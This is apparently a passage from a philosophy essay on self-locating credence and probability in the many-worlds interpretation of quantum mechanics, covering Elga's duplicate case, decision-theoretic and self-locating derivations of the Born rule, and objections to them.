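Claims 2 and 3 imply that "tails and Al" and "tails and duplicate" should have equal credence. With claim 1, this determines all four numbers.

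| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tails | 0.45 | 0.45 |

To support claim 3, Elga imagines that the researchers let only one of the two wake up, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. He says that whoever wakes has no new information about the coin.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this reasoning is circular. Suppose Al trusts his memories enough to have a credence of 0.9 that he is Al. His credence is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in "heads and Al" and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in "tails and duplicate". If he learns that one of these is true, his credence in heads should rise to 0.5. It stays at 0.1 only if he started with a credence of 1/2 that he was Al, which is what Elga set out to prove.

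Elga replied to them that claim 3 is plausible in itself and can serve as a premise. They do not find it plausible, though they consider equal credence a reasonable default when nothing favours either answer. This seems right, but a default can be reasonable without being required, and the ideal-observer definition gives a single number only if reason requires a particular credence.

### Two branches and two answers

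Self-locating belief became important in physics because of the many-worlds theory, which Hugh Everett published in 1957. In this theory, the quantum state of the universe always changes according to one deterministic equation, and every possible result of a measurement occurs.

Suppose Alice measures a particle whose state is a combination of "up" and "down". Each part has an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size is the part's weight. Let the weights be 0.9 for up and 0.1 for down. Alice would see "up" if the particle were definitely up, and "down" if it were definitely down. The equation acts on each part separately, so the measurement produces a state with two parts, one with an Alice who sees "up" and one with an Alice who sees "down". Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, uses the same reasoning to explain why nobody sees a cat that is both alive and dead.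 Contact with the surroundings soon stops the two parts from affecting each other, a process called decoherence, and physicists then call them branches.

*Many Retrocausal Worlds* (Ridley, 2025) distinguishes two problems for probability in this theory. The incoherence problem is that both results are certain to occur, so it is unclear what could have a probability of 0.9. The quantitative problem is to explain why the probabilities should equal the weights, as the Born rule requires.

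Before Alice looks at the detector, there are two versions of her in the same state of mind. Elga's rule therefore seems to give "up" a credence of 1/2, while the Born rule gives it 0.9. If she repeated the measurement ten times on similar particles, there would be 1,024 branches.

| Number of "up" results | Branches | Share of branches | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 11 | 1% | 74% |
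| 7 or 8 | 165 | 16% | 25% |
| 6 or fewer | 848 | 83% | 1% |

In real experiments of this kind, about nine in ten results are "up", which would astonish someone who counted branches but is what someone who used the weights would expect.

Counting branches also gives unstable answers. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, describe a case in which up and down have equal weights. If Alice's result is "up", a second device measures Bob's particle. There are two branches after the first measurement and three after the second, two of them with "up" for Alice. If she counted branches, her credence in "up" would rise from 1/2 to 2/3 even though her eyes were closed and she had learned nothing about her own detector. Wallace denies that there is even an approximate number of branches. Including finer details can turn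 a description with 100 branches into one with 10,000, and the proportion of branches with each result may change.

These are good reasons to reject counting, but they do not show that the weights are probabilities.

### Deriving the weights from rational choice

The physicist David Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, tried to derive the Born rule from what a rational person would pay to play certain games. He assumed that this person knows quantum theory without the Born rule, and that her preferences obey principles stated without reference to probability. For example, two payments are worth the sum of their values, and if a game is worth some amount to the player, it is worth minus that amount to the banker who pays the winnings.

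Consider a game that pays $10 for "up" and nothing for "down", when the weights are equal. Call its value V.

1. The banker loses $10 on "up" and nothing on "down", so her side of the game is worth −V.
2. If someone gives her an extra $10 whatever happens, she ends up with nothing on "up" and $10 on "down". Her position is now worth 10 − V.
3. This is the original game with the two results swapped. If swapping them makes no difference, V = 10 − V, so the game is worth $5.

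Deutsch extended this to any number of results with equal weights, and then to unequal weights. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a further measurement can split the "up" part into nine parts of weight 0.1 and leave the "down" part alone. Nine of the ten equal parts then pay $10, so the game is worth $9. A person with a credence of 0.9 in "up" would pay the same. Deutsch considered this what it means in practice to say that "up" has a probability of 0.9.

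Barnum, Caves and colleagues replied in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* (1999) that the derivation fails because it contains hidden probabilistic assumptions. The swap in step 3 may contain one. Suppose someone values the game at $7 if it pays on "up" and at $3 if it pays on "down", although the weights are equal. The banker's side of the first game is worth −$7 to her, and an extra $10 makes it worth $3, the same as the second game. Her values are consistent, and the argument rules them out only by treating the two games as the same game.

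Defenders can answer that the many-worlds theory justifies the swap. If someone destroys all records of which result paid, both games leave the universe in the same state, with $10 in one branch of weight 1/2 and nothing in another of weight 1/2. A person who preferred one game would be preferring one of two identical futures. This is a good reply, and it would not work if only one result occurred, because the choice of game could then decide whether she got any money. But the reply assumes that a rational person cares only about the final physical state, and the step to unequal weights assumes that she doesn't mind extra splitting.

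David Wallace later developed the argument into a proof from explicit principles of rational choice, including consistency over time. In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) ask why anyone should follow such principles. The usual answer, that rational people are more likely to succeed, requires first establishing what "likely" means. On some branches, people who break every principle do very well. Adlam and Barandes call them Costanza agents, after a character in the sitcom *Seinfeld* who prospers by doing the opposite of what seems sensible. Dismissing these agents as improbable would assume what the proof is meant to establish.

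A Dutch book does not avoid this problem, because it has to guarantee a loss, but on some branches of tiny weight the bookmaker behaves so strangely that he never collects his winnings. Wallace has suggested that structures with such small weights are not really there. Adlam and Barandes answer that we would need to know where the threshold lies, and why a small weight should mean a small effect on what we observe.

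However, the demand for guaranteed success is too strict. Even in a world with ordinary chances, people who ignore them will only probably do worse, as Loewer admitted. The derivation shows that someone who accepts certain principles should bet according to the weights, but not that she must accept those principles.

### Deriving the weights from uncertainty about one's branch

The physicist Lev Vaidman started instead with the incoherence problem. In his example, an experimenter takes a sleeping pill before a measurement. While she sleeps, a machine moves her to one room if the result is "up" and to an identical room if it is "down". Both results have occurred when she wakes, but she may still be uncertain which room she is in, even if she knows the complete quantum state of the universe.

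Sebens and Carroll use this kind of uncertainty to derive the Born rule. Their main premise is that Alice's credence about a detector should not depend on what happens elsewhere. *Decoherence, Branching, and the Born Rule in a Mixed-State Everettian Multiverse* (2023) states the premise in full: an agent's credence that she is in a particular subsystem should be the same in any universe that contains the same subsystems in the same states, as long as no copies of her exist outside them.

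For equal weights, they imagine two displays that respond to the same measurement. The first shows a heart or a diamond, and the second shows a club or a spade. The table shows two ways to wire the displays.

| | Branch of weight 1/2 | Other branch of weight 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original wiring | Heart, club | Diamond, spade |
| New wiring | Heart, spade | Diamond, club |

Alice has not looked at either display. Rewiring the second display should not affect her credence that the first shows a heart. It should also not affect her credence that the second shows a spade, because the second display on its own is in the same state under both wirings. With the new wiring, the heart and the spade are on the same branch, so her credences in them are equal. They must then also be equal with the original wiring, where the heart and the spade are on different branches. She should therefore assign each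 branch a credence of 1/2.

The argument does not give 1/2 when the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, because rewiring would change the weight of the spade from 0.1 to 0.9, and with it the state of the second display. We can handle this case by imagining that something far away splits the heart branch into nine equal branches. There are then ten branches of weight 0.1, and nine show a heart, so Alice's credence in a heart should be 0.9. By the main premise, it should be 0.9 even if the distant split never happens. Branch-counting violates this premise, because if Alice counted branches, the split would change her credence from 1/2 to 0.9.

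The charge of circularity concerns what counts as "the same state". Sebens and Carroll describe part of a system by a reduced density matrix, which summarises the part and leaves out its surroundings. Physicists usually justify this description on the grounds that it gives the right probabilities for measurements on the part, and those probabilities come from the Born rule. Decoherence raises a similar worry, because the branches are separate only if we may ignore very small amplitudes. Defenders can reply that amplitudes measure how much two physical states differ, whether or not anyone interprets them as probabilities. This reply makes the premise coherent, but someone who doubts that the weights should guide belief may also doubt that they determine when two situations are alike for Alice.

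The uncertainty also arises only after the measurement, though people usually want a probability before it. Sebens and Carroll accept that a person who knows the quantum state has nothing to be uncertain about before an ideal measurement, and they give separate rules for decisions made at that stage. Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, doubts that their approach can make sense of probability in a many-worlds theory at all.

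### Does probability need a selection?

Adlam and Barandes think all such derivations share a fault. We can use a dartboard's rotational symmetry to predict where a dart will land only if the player's throws have the same symmetry. In the many-worlds theory, nothing selects one branch, so nothing corresponds to the player. Alice therefore cannot use the symmetries of the quantum state to work out what to expect.

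They also object to adding the Born rule to the theory as a law. Branches, detectors and observers emerge from the quantum state and do not appear in the basic laws. In their view, a physicist therefore cannot decree that branches have probabilities, just as a chemist who derived tables and chairs from chemistry could not then decree that they are yellow.

Baxter (2026), in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, defends postulating the Born rule, arguing that collapse theories also postulate it and nobody expects a derivation there. Baxter proposes that the probabilities concern which record a future version of Alice will have in front of her, not which records will exist. He compares this to dealing four aces to four players. The ace of spades is certain to be dealt, but each player has a 1/4 probability of receiving it.

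The comparison shows that someone can be certain about the whole but uncertain about their own share. It applies less well to Alice before the measurement, because the card players are already four different people, whereas she is one person with two futures. Baxter accepts this difference but denies that it matters. He suggests a new pronoun, "we-I", for someone who will have several futures, so that Alice can say "we-I will record 'up' with probability 0.9". The pronoun makes her statement grammatical, but it doesn't explain what she should be 90 per cent confident of if she already knows that both futures will happen.

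Baxter's comparison with collapse theories is more persuasive. If a collapse theory may treat chance as basic, it is hard to see why a many-worlds theory may not. Adlam and Barandes can answer that collapse is part of the basic physics and selects one result, so its probability has something to apply to. The two sides disagree mainly about whether probability needs such a selection.

Ridley also rejects the existing derivations, but he keeps the many worlds. His theory treats past and future symmetrically. In it, the squares in the Born rule appear as a pattern in a wave function that extends through time, and people spread their credence over the region with that pattern. Baxter could fairly ask whether this step about credence is as much a postulate as his own.

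### Branch weight as what chance turns out to be

In his 2026 chapter, Wallace makes the bolder claim that if quantum theory is correct, objective probabilities are branch weights, or at least depend entirely on them. The neutron's one-half chance of decaying within 608 seconds is then a physical quantity that exists whether or not there is anyone on any branch.

He adds that this could let philosophers derive the Principal Principle from much weaker assumptions than they otherwise need. Saunders had already suggested that the best available account of what chance physically is would also explain why credence should follow it, though "at a price", presumably having to accept that the other branches exist.

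On this view, chances between 0 and 1 can exist in a deterministic universe without anyone choosing a level of description for a coin or a gas. The circularity objection is also weaker, because physicists can calculate a weight from the quantum state without mentioning chance. But calling the weight a probability is justified only if the weight should guide belief, so doing so still relies on one of the two derivations or on a postulate like Baxter's.

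Wallace's main argument for the many-worlds theory is that its rivals cannot reproduce the full range of quantum predictions, especially in quantum field theory. He therefore thinks it rash to reject successful physics because it conflicts with our philosophical assumptions. This warning is reasonable for objections to the number of worlds, but less so for objections about probability. Adlam and Barandes point out that without the Born rule, quantum theory would lack much of its empirical content. Physicists have tested the rule's probabilities and their consequences many times, in some cases to 13 decimal places. If the many-worlds theory had no probabilities, it would lose much of the evidence that Wallace cites in its favour.

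### An observer with no place in the world

Lewis wondered whether his gods are ignorant because they have "an equally perfect view" of every part of their world, and so cannot tell where they are seeing it from. An ideal observer outside the universe would have the same perfect view but no place in the world to be ignorant of. She would know that one Alice sees "up" and another sees "down", and that the branches have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Her credence in each of these facts would be 1, so the definition would have no credence between 0 and 1 to use.

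The observer could work out what Alice ought to believe before Alice looks at the detector. If either derivation succeeds, the answer is 0.9. But this would be Alice's credence, not the observer's, and it would come from the branch weight. Anyone who accepted it could define objective probability as branch weight, without referring to an observer.

We could instead put the observer on a branch, but we must then decide how much she knows about her own position. If she knows everything about it, including what the detector in front of her shows, her credence in "up" is 0 or 1. To have a credence of 0.9, she must know the contents of every branch but not the reading on her own detector. If she knows even less about her position, she may be unsure which century it is, or whether she is Alice.

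The natural choice is to let her know everything about her own branch until just before the measurement. This resembles the time-indexed version of the definition, but specifies a place as well as a date. At that moment, however, she knows exactly where she is, and neither result has happened yet. Saunders and Wallace once proposed that "I" refers to a whole life from birth to death, so two people with different futures already exist and share a past. She could then be unsure which of them she is. Adlam and Barandes reply that this would at most make her uncertainty meaningful, without showing that the probability should be 0.9.

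Placing the observer on a branch at random can't define the probability of an outcome, because we would already need that probability to choose how to place her. Adlam and Barandes describe a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. The share of red marbles is 43 per cent, but there is no probability of red until someone picks a marble, and it is 43 per cent only if every marble is equally likely to be picked. Similarly, the probability of "up" is 1/2 if the observer is equally likely to be placed on either of Alice's two branches, and 0.9 if she is placed in proportion to their weights.
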